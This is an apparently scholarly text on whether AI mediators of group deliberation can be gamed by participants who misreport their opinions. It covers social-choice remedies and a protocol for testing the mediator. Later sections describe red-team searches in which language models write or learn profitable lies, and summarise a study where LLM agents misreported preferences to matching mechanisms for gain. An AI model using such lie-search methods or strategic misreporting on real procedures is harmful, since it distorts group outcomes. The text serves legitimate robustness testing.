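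One rater among many also has little influence over a pooled model. In the example with A, B and C, if there are 1,000 raters, one of them can lower A's average win share by only 0.05 percentage points. A leads by five points, so 101 raters would have to lie to put B ahead. The results in which a single rater has a large effect come from methods that estimate how strongly each person feels and let one person claim an enormous weight.

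An organised campaign could recruit 101 people, especially if the developer collects feedback from anyone who uses the system. Participants would also have a stronger motive to give strategic feedback if a city ran a mediator every year and retrained it on the previous year's sessions, because they would be training the system that handles their own future disputes.

A single rater may have the most influence in a personalized model, where influence depends on how many raters hold similar views. If ten of 5,000 raters oppose compulsory voting on religious grounds, each supplies a tenth of the most relevant evidence on what such people want. One of them, or an outsider who imitates their opinions, could noticeably change how the mediator fills in the simulated ballots of later participants who share that view.

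## Rules that make honest reporting the best choice, and what they cost

The theorems about dictators and lotteries depend on assumptions, and a designer who can drop one may be able to make honesty every participant's best choice. The designer can limit the mediator to questions on which people's preferences fall along a line, offer only two statements, draw the result by lot, or charge people for influence. If none of these suits the group, the designer can try to make lying unrewarding in practice by enlarging the group, splitting it into groups of three, or keeping people from learning each other's views.

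### Preferences along one line

The exception for single-peaked preferences, under which people like a statement less the further it lies from their favourite, requires everyone to place the statements in the same left-to-right order. List, Luskin and colleagues point out in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013) that any one person's ranking is single-peaked along some order, such as the ranking itself. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with first discussing such preferences, in 1948. Black showed that choosing the median of the reported favourites is strategy-proof and that this median wins every pairwise majority vote.

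Suppose five people's ideal levels of compulsion, on a scale from 0 to 100, are 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90. The mean is 42 and the median is 30. If the mediator uses the mean, the fourth person can report 100 instead of 60 and raise the result to 50, closer to his ideal. If the mediator uses the median, the same false report leaves the result at 30.

In general, a participant whose favourite lies above the median can't gain by misreporting it. Any report at or above the median leaves the result unchanged. A lower report either leaves it unchanged or moves it down, further from his favourite on the same side, so he likes it less. The same argument in reverse covers anyone below the median, and a participant whose favourite is the median already has what he wants. The argument doesn't depend on what the others report, so it holds even if they lie.

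A group also can't benefit all its members by lying together. To raise the median, at least one person whose favourite is at or below it has to report something above it, and that person is worse off when the median rises.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, described all the alternatives to the plain median. He considered rules in which people report only their favourite point, and asked which of them are strategy-proof, anonymous and efficient, meaning that no other point would suit somebody better and nobody worse. The answer is that the designer adds some fixed ballots to the real ones, fewer than there are participants, and takes the median of them all. With five participants he can add four. In the example, the choice of fixed ballots has these effects:

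| Fixed ballots | Result | How the rule behaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 30 | It returns the ordinary median |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | It returns the lowest favourite |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | It stays at 50 unless all five people are on the same side |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 40 | It reacts to how widely opinions spread, and here comes close to the mean |

All four rules are strategy-proof, so a designer can favor the status quo or approximate an average without rewarding exaggeration.

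A drawback of the plain median is that it ignores how far away dissenters are. The people at 60 and 90 could both move to 31 or both move to 100, and the result would still be 30. In a group split 3–2, the majority member closest to the minority sets the position. The median would also remove the extra weight that the Habermas Machine's revised statements gave to minorities, which a designer might value. Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a similar loss in their pessimistic median for training data.

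### Whether group statements lie on a line

The median rule needs a known line along which to order people's positions, and *Triadic Consensus* (Goel and Lee, 2012) explains why this makes it impractical. The organiser and participants may not know the line. Even on a familiar scale such as liberal to conservative, people can't easily say where they stand, since hardly anyone thinks of themselves as "seventy percent liberal".

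A mediator could avoid this by preparing an ordered list of, say, 11 statements on compulsory voting, from outright opposition to support for heavy fines, before it reads anyone's opinion. Each participant would pick a favourite, and the mediator would return the median one. If preferences are single-peaked along the list, nobody has a reason to lie. But the mediator could no longer draft statements from what people wrote. If it uses their opinions to write the list or edit the winning statement, a slanted opinion can change the result in ways the proof doesn't cover.

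Participants may find it easier to say what they could accept than to name a favourite. Miller (2026), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, studies rules that combine ranges of acceptable positions. If three people accept 1 to 6, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5, the median of the lower ends is 2 and the median of the upper ends is 5, so the group's range is 2 to 5. A majority vote on each point would accept 2 to 3 and 4 to 5 but reject the gap between them. Taking medians of the endpoints is strategy-proof if people prefer one range to another whenever both its ends are closer to the ends of their own range, but averaging the endpoints is not. Miller suggests that developers might use such rules to judge whether a language model's answers lean too far left or right. A mediator could use them to decide which drafts the group would tolerate. It would still have to choose one of those drafts, and a participant who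 cared about that choice might misstate their limits.

Most drafts differ in more than one respect. Only eight of the 24 possible rankings of four drafts fit any given line, and if five people ranked the drafts at random, their rankings would all fit a common line less than 5 per cent of the time. Real rankings are less random, but those of people who weigh compulsion against spending, privacy and fairness may still not fit a common line.

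A mediator can then take the median on each dimension, which stays strategy-proof as long as people judge each dimension separately. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) extends its description of the strategy-proof rules to this case. When people's views on one dimension depend on the outcome on another, honesty can backfire. Suppose three people vote on two clauses, one for compulsion and one for spending on turnout. The first wants both, but would rather have neither than compulsion alone. The second wants only compulsion, and the third wants neither. If all three vote honestly, compulsion passes 2–1 and spending fails 2–1. If the first person votes against compulsion instead, both clauses fail, which he prefers.

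Separate medians can also miss the obvious compromises that a mediator is meant to find. Suppose three people each want full support for a different measure (a publicity campaign, easier registration or weekend polling) and no mention of the other two. The median on each measure is no support, so the statement endorses none of them. If dissatisfaction grows with straight-line distance from a person's ideal, all three would prefer a statement that gives each measure a third of full support, because it lies 0.82 from everyone's ideal instead of 1.

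### Whether discussion creates a line

People who disagree about what to do may still come to agree on what they disagree about. List and colleagues call this meta-agreement. In their energy policy example, participants may learn that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between. Someone who cares most about the environment will then probably rank wind first, gas second and coal last.

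They tested the idea with nine Deliberative Polls, events at which a random sample of citizens spends a weekend discussing an issue and questioning experts. For each of 13 issues, they calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted one common order. The share rose by an average of 10.1 percentage points. It rose by 13.4 points on the ten issues that had received less public attention, and fell by 0.6 points on the three prominent ones, such as whether Australia should become a republic. On average, however, participants agreed slightly less about which option was best. The share rose by 14.7 points among those who knew more at the end and by 5.2 points among the rest, so people seem to have been learning about the issue and not just copying politicians.

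These results are modestly encouraging for a mediator. On the seven least prominent issues, the average share of people whose preferences fit a single line rose from about 49 to 63 per cent, so more than a third still did not fit. Mediators often handle prominent subjects such as immigration, where the polls showed no gain, and members of a Habermas Machine session do not talk to each other. In computer simulations, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021, *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*) found that deliberation tended to produce majority cycles instead of removing them when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions.

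The median offers some protection even if only part of the group has single-peaked preferences. The proof applies to each participant separately, so anyone with such preferences has no reason to lie, whatever the others want or report.

### Choosing between two statements

When participants choose between two statements, voting for the one they like less can only help it win, so majority voting is strategy-proof. In *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) list several properties one might want in a voting rule, including equal treatment of voters and of alternatives and resistance to lies by individuals and coalitions. They prove that if any rule has all these properties for a given set of possible preferences, majority rule is the only one that does.

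The Habermas Machine's final choice between the first and the revised winner is therefore safe taken alone, but the earlier stages are not. Suppose F is the first winner, R and S are revised drafts, and the members' true preferences are as follows:

- P1: F, R, S
- P2: F, S, R
- P3: R, F, S
- P4: R, S, F
- P5: S, R, F

If everyone is honest, R beats S by 3–2 and then beats F by 3–2. If P1 votes for S over R, S goes through to the final vote. Everyone then votes honestly, F beats S by 3–2, and P1 gets his favourite. Each vote is between two statements and could not be manipulated on its own. P1 can manipulate the sequence because his first vote decides which statement F will face.

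He could pursue the same aim in the critique round. A participant who likes the first winner wants the revision to fail, so he might send a confusing critique or ask for changes that he expects the others to dislike. The members can still reject a bad revision in the final vote, but they lose the better one that an honest critique might have produced.

Only a session confined to two prepared statements would be safe throughout, and that would be a referendum.

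### Drawing the statement by lot

If a mediator applied random dictatorship to the members' rankings of its drafts, no member could gain by misreporting his ranking, but he might still gain by misreporting his opinion, which shapes the drafts. To prevent that too, the mediator would have to draw one member at random first and write the statement from his text alone. Nobody could then gain by posing as more extreme or more moderate than he is, because his opinion would either have no effect or be the only one used.

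Drawing one member's position at random gives up compromise. With ideal points of 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90, the draw leaves members 32 points from their ideal on average, compared with 24 under the median. The person at 90 does better under the draw (48 points away on average, compared with 60), and a group that regularly overrides the same minority might value that. But one session in five would present a statement at 90 as the group's position, which would be false as an account of what the five members can jointly accept.

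A designer might keep an ordinary vote and occasionally use a lottery instead, as a deterrent. To deter burial, the lottery would have to use more than voters' first choices, because a person who buries a rival still ranks his favourite first. For instance, it could draw one ballot and two statements, then adopt whichever statement the ballot ranks higher.

In the earlier example of burial under the Schulze method, P1 truly ranked three statements B, A, C. By ranking C above A, he raised B's chance of winning from zero to 40 per cent. Suppose he values B at 1, A at 0.5 and C at 0. When the vote decides, the lie gains him 0.2 on average. When the lottery decides, he loses 0.5 if it draws both his ballot (one chance in five) and the pair A and C (one in three), and otherwise loses nothing, so his average loss is 1/30. To deter him, the lottery would have to replace the vote in at least six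 sessions out of seven. This assumes that he knows the other ballots. Using the lottery less often would deter someone who had to guess them.

### Charging for influence

To use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism to choose a group statement, the mediator would ask participants how much each candidate statement is worth to them and pick the one with the highest total. Suppose statement S is worth £40 to P1 and £5 to P2, and statement T is worth £10 to each of P3, P4 and P5. S wins by £45 to £30. Without P1, T would have won by £30 to £5, so P1's report costs the others £25, which P1 pays. P2 pays nothing because S would have won without P2's report.

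If P1 claims that S is worth £100 to him, he still pays £25. If P3 claims £30 for T, T wins by £50 to £45, but P3 then owes £25 for a result worth £10 to him. No participant can gain by lying on their own.

The example also shows the drawbacks. Three of the five members preferred T but were outweighed by one person's £40. The members can't share out P1's £25 payment, because P3 could then raise his own share by overstating his preference just enough to increase P1's bill. Members can also gain by lying together. If P3 and P4 both claim £100, T wins and neither of them pays, because either claim alone is enough for T to win.

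A civic group is unlikely to accept such a scheme because the scheme is designed to let people pay for influence over the result, and most democracies forbid buying votes.

Other payments reward accurate written reports instead of charging for influence. *ElicitationGPT* (2024) describes a way to score reports such as students' reviews of each other's work. A language model extracts the main points from the reviews and scores each student by how well their review matches the instructor's on those points. If the model interprets the reviews perfectly, students do best by reporting what they believe the instructor would say. Students who haven't read the work can't expect to score higher than they would by answering "I don't know", even if they write text designed to fool the model.

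*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) considers advisers who report in prose about some state of the world. Software uses published rules to turn each report into an official record, and a report counts as faithful if it produces the same record as the truth would. All faithful paraphrases have the same effect, so an honest adviser gains nothing by searching for the best wording.

A mediator could adopt the official record, but it has no independent evidence to score a participant's opinion against. An instructor's review exists independently of the student's, whereas the only evidence of what a participant wants is what he says and does. If the mediator paid him when his opinion correctly predicted his later ranking of the drafts, he could slant both the same way and collect the money.

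### Large groups

Many procedures that people can manipulate in small groups become nearly safe from manipulation in large ones. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) develops a standard for this, mainly for auctions and the allocation of places or goods. The standard requires honesty to be approximately the best choice once the market is large enough. For example, a buyer in a huge auction can hardly move the price, and if she treats the price as fixed, her best strategy is to report honestly what she would pay.

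In a group of five, no member can assume that their vote won't change the result. If each of the other members is equally likely to support either of two statements, one person's vote breaks a tie 37.5 per cent of the time in a group of five, 8 per cent in a group of 101 and 0.8 per cent in a group of 10,001. When an assembly of thousands splits into groups of five to use a mediator, its size doesn't help at that stage, because each member still has one of the five votes on their group's statement.

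A large group also encourages honesty less in a vote than in an auction. A buyer who can't move the price still gains from an honest bid, because the bid determines what she takes home. A group statement is the same for everybody, so a voter who can't change it has no reason to lie, but also no reason to vote carefully. The argument about group size covers only ballots, since a prompt injection can succeed even in a large group.

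*Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) identifies another limit of large-market standards, which cover one person's incentives at a time and assume that each person will settle for an approximately optimal strategy. If thousands of people each pursue a tiny gain in the same direction, together they may change the result.

### Groups of three

Triadic Consensus, which Goel and Lee proposed in 2012, reaches a group decision through a series of three-person votes. Each participant submits one proposal and starts with the same number of balls in an urn. The organiser draws three balls, and each ball's owner votes for one of the other two owners. If someone gets two votes, that person gets all three balls. If each gets one vote, the organiser removes all three balls. The drawing continues until one person owns all the remaining balls, and that person's proposal wins.

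This procedure approximates the median without anyone needing to know the line, because when three people vote honestly, the one in the middle gets two votes. Goel and Lee calculate that with 10,000 participants and single-peaked preferences, the winner would lie within 50 places of the median with 95 per cent probability, after an average of 177 comparisons per person.

But honest voting is not always the best reply. Suppose four people with one ball each hold positions 0, 5, 6 and 7, and the organiser draws the balls at 0, 5 and 7. If all three vote honestly, 5 wins. But if the person at 7 votes for 0, each position gets one vote, all three balls disappear, and 6 wins, which he prefers to 5. The person at 5 can prevent this by voting for 0 instead of 7. He still wins if the others vote honestly, but if the person at 7 votes for 0, then 0 wins the round and takes all three balls. Goel and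 Lee prove that if all participants vote defensively in this way, nobody gains by doing otherwise, and every proposal has the same chance of winning as under honest voting. They call this a quasi-truthful equilibrium. The result requires that positions lie on a line and that participants' losses grow at least in proportion to distance.

*Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making* (Goel and Lee, 2016) extends the approach to opinions arranged in a grid or a branching tree, and more generally to any structure where every three people have a position that would win a majority among them. It also proves that no sequence of two-person meetings can reliably approximate the median, even if everyone is honest, because two people who have to treat each other as equals can't outvote an extremist the way three people can. The extension still excludes many kinds of disagreement. Goel and Lee cite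 a theorem by Nehring and Puppe that strategy-proof rules without a dictator or a built-in favourite exist only for preferences with this kind of structure.

A mediator could run such a process with written opinions as the proposals, since each person only has to read two texts and choose one. It works less well for a group of five. Goel and Lee's formula implies that, with one ball each, the median proposal wins 37.5 per cent of the time and the two most extreme ones win 6.25 per cent each. With 20 balls each, the median proposal wins about 96 per cent of the time, but the drawing takes hundreds of rounds. The equilibrium also requires each person to know roughly where the others stand, and the winning text is one member's proposal with no redrafting.

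### Keeping participants in the dark

Dowding and van Hees (2006) point out in *In Praise of Manipulation* that to manipulate a vote, a person needs to know his own preferences, everyone else's preferences and how the rule works. A designer can try to withhold the last two. Hiding the others' preferences is useful because a participant who ranked a rival dishonestly low without knowing the other rankings would hurt himself more often than he helped himself.

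But knowing little about other voters does not generally make honesty the best choice. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) considers voters who know nothing about particular people and regard everyone else's ballot as a random draw from the same population. If honesty must be best for such voters whatever they believe about that population, any rule that treats voters alike and meets a very weak unanimity requirement must be close to random dictatorship. A participant who expects most people to oppose compulsory voting already has such a belief about the population.

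Hiding the voting rule is harder to defend than hiding the ballots. Members who don't know the rule can't check the count, so the operator could favour a statement without anyone noticing. People who use the mediator often may also work out the rule, which would give them an advantage over newcomers. Choosing the rule at random after the ballots are in would be fairer, but Gibbard's theorem on lotteries would then apply to the whole procedure, including the draw.

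Secrecy about other members' views can be temporary. An organiser could publish the rule in advance, keep opinions and rankings private until the session ends, and then release them without names so that members can verify the result. This secrecy protects a single session, but not a later one in which the same group discusses a similar question.

### Whether strategic voting does harm

Dowding and van Hees question whether a designer should try to prevent manipulation at all. They distinguish sincere manipulation, in which a voter wants the option he votes for to win, from insincere manipulation, in which he votes for something he does not want in order to help something else. A Ralph Nader supporter who voted for Al Gore in the 2000 American presidential election manipulated sincerely, because he wanted Gore to win and thought that was the best result possible. Dowding and van Hees compare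 him to someone who buys beer because he can't afford champagne.

Such voting can lead a group to compromise. In the earlier example of instant runoff, two of nine voters abandoned their favourite for their second choice, and the group chose the statement that a majority preferred to each of the others. Dowding and van Hees also cite Nicholas Miller, who showed that when a group votes on proposals one after another, strategic voting by everyone can produce a result that they all prefer to the result of honest voting. MacIntyre (2002), in *|n| cheers for democracy*, argues that misrepresentation need never harm a majority and may benefit one.

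These arguments support only some of what a mediator's users might do. Dowding and van Hees show that plurality voting permits only sincere manipulation, but near-duplicate drafts easily split the vote under that rule. Burial under the Schulze method is insincere, since P1 ranked C above A without wanting C. A participant who poses as a dissenter when giving his opinion is also insincere. Miller's result also requires everyone to vote strategically, but perhaps only one member of a mediated group will know how.

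Dowding and van Hees accept that unequal information is a problem, but they blame the inequality rather than the manipulation. In their view, the chance to vote strategically gives citizens a reason to understand their procedures and to learn what others want. A mediator that keeps group members apart offers little of that benefit, because they can't learn what the others want until the session is over.

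## How to test a mediator for manipulation

How much harm a liar does depends on what he gains and what the others lose, and a tester can estimate both by experiment. The manipulation gain is how much better a participant fares, by his true preference, when he misreports than when he is honest. As before, h is his honest report, a is the report he submits instead, o stands for everyone else's reports and M is the mediator. If u(s) is the value he truly places on statement s, then

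gain(a) = E[u(M(a, o))] − E[u(M(h, o))],

where E is the average over the mediator's random draws. A negative gain means that the lie backfired. If a lie has a positive gain for even one participant in one group, the mediator is not strategy-proof on average.

Holliday and colleagues divided a similar difference by the gap between how much a voter values his favorite and least favorite candidates, which let them compare elections. A mediator has no fixed list of statements to choose from, so it is simpler to measure the gain on a scale of agreement from 1 to 7. In the experiment on the Habermas Machine's predecessor, people whose opinions the model had not seen agreed with the statement 0.47 points less than those whose opinions it had seen. A lie that gains 0.2 points therefore raises the liar's agreement a little under half as much as having the model read his opinion does.

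### Why the reward model should not be the judge

The personalized reward model, which predicts how much a participant would agree with any statement, is a poor judge of the result if its input includes the false opinion, because it then scores the result by the preference the participant pretended to have. If a man mildly favours compulsory voting but demands heavy fines, the model would predict that he strongly agrees with a statement endorsing heavy fines, even if he dislikes it.

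Even when the model is given the participant's honest opinion, it can overrate the winning statement, because the mediator used the same model to choose it. A draft can win because people like it or because the model overrates it. Suppose 16 drafts are equally good for a participant, the model's errors have a standard deviation of half a point, and the participant's predicted scores alone decide the winner. The winner's predicted score will then be about 0.9 points too high.

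The effect is smaller in a group of five, where other people's scores count too. But the effect still inflates the honest result more than the dishonest one, because the mediator chose the dishonest one using a different text. The reward model therefore tends to underestimate what people gain by lying, especially when a lie corrects one of the model's mistakes. If the model scores statements wrongly for an honest participant, it will also undervalue the better statement he could have got by exaggerating.

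The participant is the best judge of the statements, but he can't rate thousands of them. A tester can instead predict his ratings with a separate model, trained on other people's ratings and given his honest opinion and his rankings from the recorded session. The tester should first check how well this model predicts unseen ratings. The model's random errors only make the test less precise. A systematic error, such as rating long statements too highly, biases the result if lies tend to produce longer statements.

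### Replaying recorded groups

The Habermas Machine's data are public, so a tester can change one text in a recorded session and run the mediator again. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, did this for another purpose. They replaced participants' critiques with ones that a language model had written and compared the revised statements. A test of manipulation could work like this:

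1. Pick a recorded group and choose one member at random as the manipulator.
2. Take his recorded opinion as the honest text. Have a language model write a misreport and several honest paraphrases, all of similar length.
3. Run the mediator many times on each version, leaving the other members' opinions unchanged.
4. Have the judge score every result by the manipulator's honest opinion, without knowing which version produced it.
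5. Subtract the average score for the paraphrases from the average score for the misreport.
6. Repeat with other groups, counting each group as one pair.

The test can use a recorded opinion even if it was insincere. A strategy-proof mediator must give nobody a reason to lie, whatever their preference, so the manipulator can be an imaginary person who believes what the real participant wrote. However, an insincere participant's recorded rankings could still mislead the judge.

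The paraphrases are needed because a misreport written by a language model differs from the recorded opinion in style as well as content. Suppose the original opinion leads to an average score of 4.6, the paraphrases to 4.9 and the misreport to 5.0. Comparing the misreport with the original suggests a gain of 0.4 points, but 0.3 of that comes from better writing and 0.1 from lying. Human readers should check that the paraphrases keep the original position and that the misreport changes it.

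The right comparison also depends on how the tester defines strategy-proofness. The most lenient definition requires only that some honest text do as well as any lie, so a lie violates it only by beating the best honest paraphrase, not just the average one. A tester who picks the best of 50 lies should compare it with the best of 50 honest paraphrases.

Replay is most reliable for the opening stage. The other members wrote their opinions before seeing any draft, so a change in one person's opinion would not have affected what they wrote. But their rankings and critiques respond to particular drafts, and a changed opinion leads to drafts they never saw. The tester can stop at the four drafts that survive the simulated elections and score those. Testing the later stages requires simulating the members' votes and critiques.

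### How many groups the test needs

Even two runs on the same opinions can produce different statements, so a single comparison says little. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, use a standard formula for the number of groups that a paired comparison requires:

G = (z₁ + z₂)² / d², rounded up.

Here d is the difference to be detected, divided by the standard deviation of the differences between pairs. z₁ is 1.96 for a significance level of 5 per cent, which is the chance of a false alarm when the true gain is zero. z₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting a gain of the stated size.

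If the tester wants to detect a gain of 0.2 points and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, d is one-sixth and the test needs about 283 pairs. Both inputs are assumptions, and a small pilot study should replace the standard deviation with a measured value. For a gain of 0.47 points, the same size as the effect of leaving out a person's opinion, 52 pairs would be enough.

More runs per group can reduce the number of groups. The differences vary partly because lying really pays more in some groups than in others, and partly because the mediator samples at random. If the standard deviation between groups is τ, the standard deviation between runs is σ, and each version gets m runs, the standard deviation of the differences is

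√(τ² + 2σ²/m).

With assumed values of 0.6 for τ and about 0.73 for σ, one run per version gives the 1.2 points used above. Ten runs per version reduce that to 0.68, so 92 groups are enough. Even with unlimited runs, the test would still need 71 groups, because more runs don't average out the differences between groups.

Testing several kinds of lie further increases the number of pairs needed for each, because every added test is another chance of a false alarm. To correct for this, Parisi and colleagues divide the significance level by the number of comparisons. A tester who does the same for 20 kinds of lie, with one run per version, needs 538 pairs for each kind.

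### Searching for the best lie

The simplest method is to test a fixed list of strategies that participants might think of, such as exaggerating, leaving out a concession, posing as a dissenter or attacking the likely compromise. The results are easy to interpret, but a clever participant may find a strategy that works better than any on the list.

A language model can search more widely by writing 50 variants of an opinion, running each through the mediator, and rewriting the ones that do best. The best score can easily be due to luck. If none of the variants gains anything and each estimate has a standard error of 0.3 points, the best of 50 will still seem to gain about 0.7 points. The tester therefore has to rerun the winning text and estimate its gain from the new results alone.

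A third method is to train a model to turn any honest opinion into a strategic one. Holliday and colleagues did this for voting, training neural networks to turn a voter's preferences into a strategic ballot. With more than six candidates there are too many possible rankings for their method, so they plan to use reinforcement learning instead. A model that writes opinions would need a similar approach, with the manipulation gain as its reward. The tester should measure the model's success on people and questions outside its training data.

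The result also depends on what the manipulator knows. A search that tries each variant on a recorded group in effect uses the other members' opinions, which a real participant has not seen. The table lists some levels of knowledge worth testing.

| What the manipulator knows | Whom this resembles |
|---|---|
| The question only | A newcomer |
| The question and how the mediator works | A regular user |
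| Also the first winning draft | A participant writing a critique |
| Also the others' opinions | An agent on Habermolt, or a member whose colleagues have told him their views |
| All of this, with a copy of the mediator to experiment on | An attacker with access to the same models |

A sensible first test is the bottom row of the table, the best-informed manipulator, acting alone in a small group. Extra knowledge cannot hurt someone who uses it well, so if this manipulator gains almost nothing, those who know less should gain no more. Testing all five levels of knowledge with three group sizes and one, two or five manipulators would take 45 experiments. With 92 groups in each experiment, and ten runs each of an honest and a dishonest version of every group, that makes 82,800 runs. The Habermas Machine writes 64 drafts each time it turns a group's opinions into the first four statements,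 so it would write about 5.3 million drafts.

In larger groups each member probably has less influence, so the gain is smaller and harder to detect. If the gain falls from 0.2 points in a group of five to 0.05 in a group of 20 and the standard deviation stays at 1.2, the test needs 4,521 pairs instead of 283. Larger groups may also contain more manipulators, who may reinforce each other or cancel each other out depending on whether they want the same thing or opposite things.

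The tester should also measure what the other members lose. In a group of five, a lie that gains its author 0.2 points and takes 0.1 from each of the others reduces the group's total by 0.2. A small gain to the liar can come with a much larger loss to the group. In one of the examples with strategic raters, a lie gained the rater 0.01 and reduced the total reward from 3.96 to 0.01. Some lies may help everyone, if they correct an error by the reward model. The tester should report the result for the worst-off member separately, because an average can hide a heavy loss to one person. A session in which everybody lies should be compared with one in which everybody is honest, because all the members may end up worse off when they all lie.

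### What a failed search proves

Even a long search may miss the best lie, so the largest gain it finds is only a lower bound on the largest gain possible. For example, the networks that Holliday and colleagues trained gained little under instant runoff, although an ideal manipulator who knew every ballot gained a lot.

For rankings, the researchers could calculate this ideal by trying every possible ballot. A tester has no such benchmark for written opinions, because nobody can try every possible paragraph. But the tester can check the search itself by building a weakness into the mediator, for instance by replacing the Schulze method with an average of the predicted scores, which rewards exaggeration. If the search finds no profitable lie even then, its failure to find one in the original mediator is little evidence that none exists.

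### Simulated participants

To replay a session beyond the first drafts, the tester needs a model of how the other members would respond to texts they never saw. Jarrett and colleagues use the term "digital representative" for a model that acts for a particular person in a group decision. They judge it by the final outcomes. A good representative leads to the same expected payoffs as the real person would, whichever mediator from a given set the group uses. They argue that it doesn't have to reproduce the person's words, because some differences in wording don't affect the result. But it isn't enough for each reply to look plausible, because small errors can build up over several rounds.

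Their data covered 1,662 discussions with 2,290 participants in groups of three to five. They fine-tuned two versions of Chinchilla, with one billion and 30 billion parameters, to write a participant's critique of the draft, given the question and the participant's opinion. They trained the models on 1,332 discussions and tested them on the other 330, which involved different people and questions. The mediator then revised its draft using either one simulated critique or a whole group's.

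A reward model from the earlier research estimated how much the participants would agree with the revised statements. When critiques from the untuned models replaced participants' real ones, those participants' estimated agreement was significantly lower than for the statement based on their real critiques. When the replacements came from the fine-tuned models, estimated agreement was about the same for both statements.

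The researchers also had a larger language model, PaLM 2, compare the revised statements with those based on the real critiques. The score was 13 per cent below the best possible when the small untuned model wrote one critique, and 30 per cent below when it wrote all of them. Jarrett and colleagues observed that the mediator disregards outlier critiques, and they attribute the smaller effect of a single critique to this.

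That would be reassuring about a lone manipulator, but the evidence is weak. The untuned model's critiques were poor imitations, not attempts to influence the statement. In the Habermas Machine study, the revised statements gave minorities more than proportional weight, so the mediator doesn't ignore every objection from a few members. The first measure also found a significant loss for a person whose single critique had been replaced. A lie could therefore matter a great deal to its author while barely changing the text, so the test should measure the statement's value to the participant rather than the difference between texts.

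Simulated members can also be too agreeable. One participant accepted a tax on wealth but warned that a severe one would drive rich people away. The small fine-tuned model replaced this response with a general endorsement of the draft, while the larger one kept the warning. If simulated members approve of everything, a liar would get his way too easily in a test of manipulation.

The experiment has other limits as a basis for such tests. It simulated only critiques, so the method is untested for opinions and votes. The reward model used to score the results came from the same line of research as the mediator, and no people checked its scores. The representatives were trained on data from participants who had little reason to lie, so they can stand in only for honest members. Jarrett and colleagues intend them for simulation only and say that the final evaluation must involve real people.

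### AI agents that misreport

A language model could play the manipulator instead. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested how AI agents report rankings in matching markets, where a central procedure assigns, for example, students to schools. In each trial, five agents applied for five places. They gave every agent a true ranking and, to make lying as easy as possible, told it everyone's preferences. They tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash under five procedures, with 100 trials for each combination of procedure, model, setting and set of preferences.

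The procedures differ in how they treat applications:

- Under deferred acceptance, applicants apply in order of preference, and a school provisionally keeps its best applicant so far. Applying to a popular school first costs nothing, so honesty is the best strategy for applicants.
- Under the Boston mechanism, acceptances are final. An applicant whom a popular school rejects may find his second choice full, so it can pay to rank a safer school first.
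- Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance changes deferred acceptance to give applicants better places, but it sometimes rewards lying.
- Under top trading cycles, applicants in effect exchange their priorities at different schools.
- Under random serial dictatorship, applicants choose in random order.

Honesty is always the best strategy under the last two as well. The table compares how often the agents submitted their true rankings with the rates Hoshino and colleagues cite from earlier experiments with people.

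| Procedure | Strategy-proof for applicants | Honest AI agents | Honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | 30–72% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | 65–70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% |
| Boston | No | Lowest of the five | No rate given, but widespread misreporting |

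The agents' figures for the first two procedures are averages across two sets of preferences that an earlier experiment also used with people. In that experiment, about 55 per cent of people were honest under deferred acceptance and about 70 per cent under the efficiency-adjusted version. The agents received the same instructions as those people, so this is the closest comparison in the study.

The agents often got a place they preferred by lying about their preferences under the Boston mechanism. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, their lies often backfired, even when a profitable lie existed. An AI mediator is harder to predict than either procedure, so a language model that tries to manipulate it may also choose bad lies. A test that only asks a model to get a better result by lying could therefore make the mediator look safer than it is.

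The study also shows why a tester should not judge how manipulable a procedure is by how often agents lie. Gemini lied more often under top trading cycles, where lying never helps, than under the efficiency-adjusted version, where it sometimes does. Across all conditions, the agents were also less honest when the researchers described the task as a job market (58 per cent of the time) than when they described it as choosing a school or nursery (62 per cent). Participants could likewise lie to a mediator more on some subjects than on others, even if the possible gain is the same.

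Some agents named the procedure or its best strategy in their reasoning, although their instructions mentioned neither. They had probably learned this from published texts about matching. Far less has been written about how to slant an opinion for an AI mediator, so agents may be worse at that at first and improve as people publish successful tactics. The study also covered only two models and small markets, and its agents ranked five options rather than giving opinions in their own words.

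### Tests with people

The experiments with people show that many misreport even when lying can't help them. They may not realise that honesty is the best strategy, may distrust the procedure, or may find it too complicated. People may therefore give dishonest opinions even to a mediator that has been proven strategy-proof, so their dishonesty doesn't prove that lying helps them.

People also miss chances to gain by lying. According to Hoshino and colleagues, Featherstone and Niederle found that many people submitted dishonest rankings under the Boston mechanism but did not find the best lie, even with practice in simple markets. In these matching experiments each person receives a place of his own, whereas everyone in a mediated group receives the same statement, so a participant in a mediated group may care less about the result and put less effort into lying.

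Studies in which nothing depends on the statement reveal little about manipulation, because participants have no reason to lie. Parisi and colleagues offer a better template. In two experiments with 879 participants, groups of three discussed how to divide donations from a real budget of $7,200 among nine charities. Each group completed three rounds, with three charities per round. In every round, members privately chose a division, chatted by text for five minutes, and privately chose again. The first experiment compared three AI models as facilitators, and the second compared two styles of facilitation with an unaided discussion.

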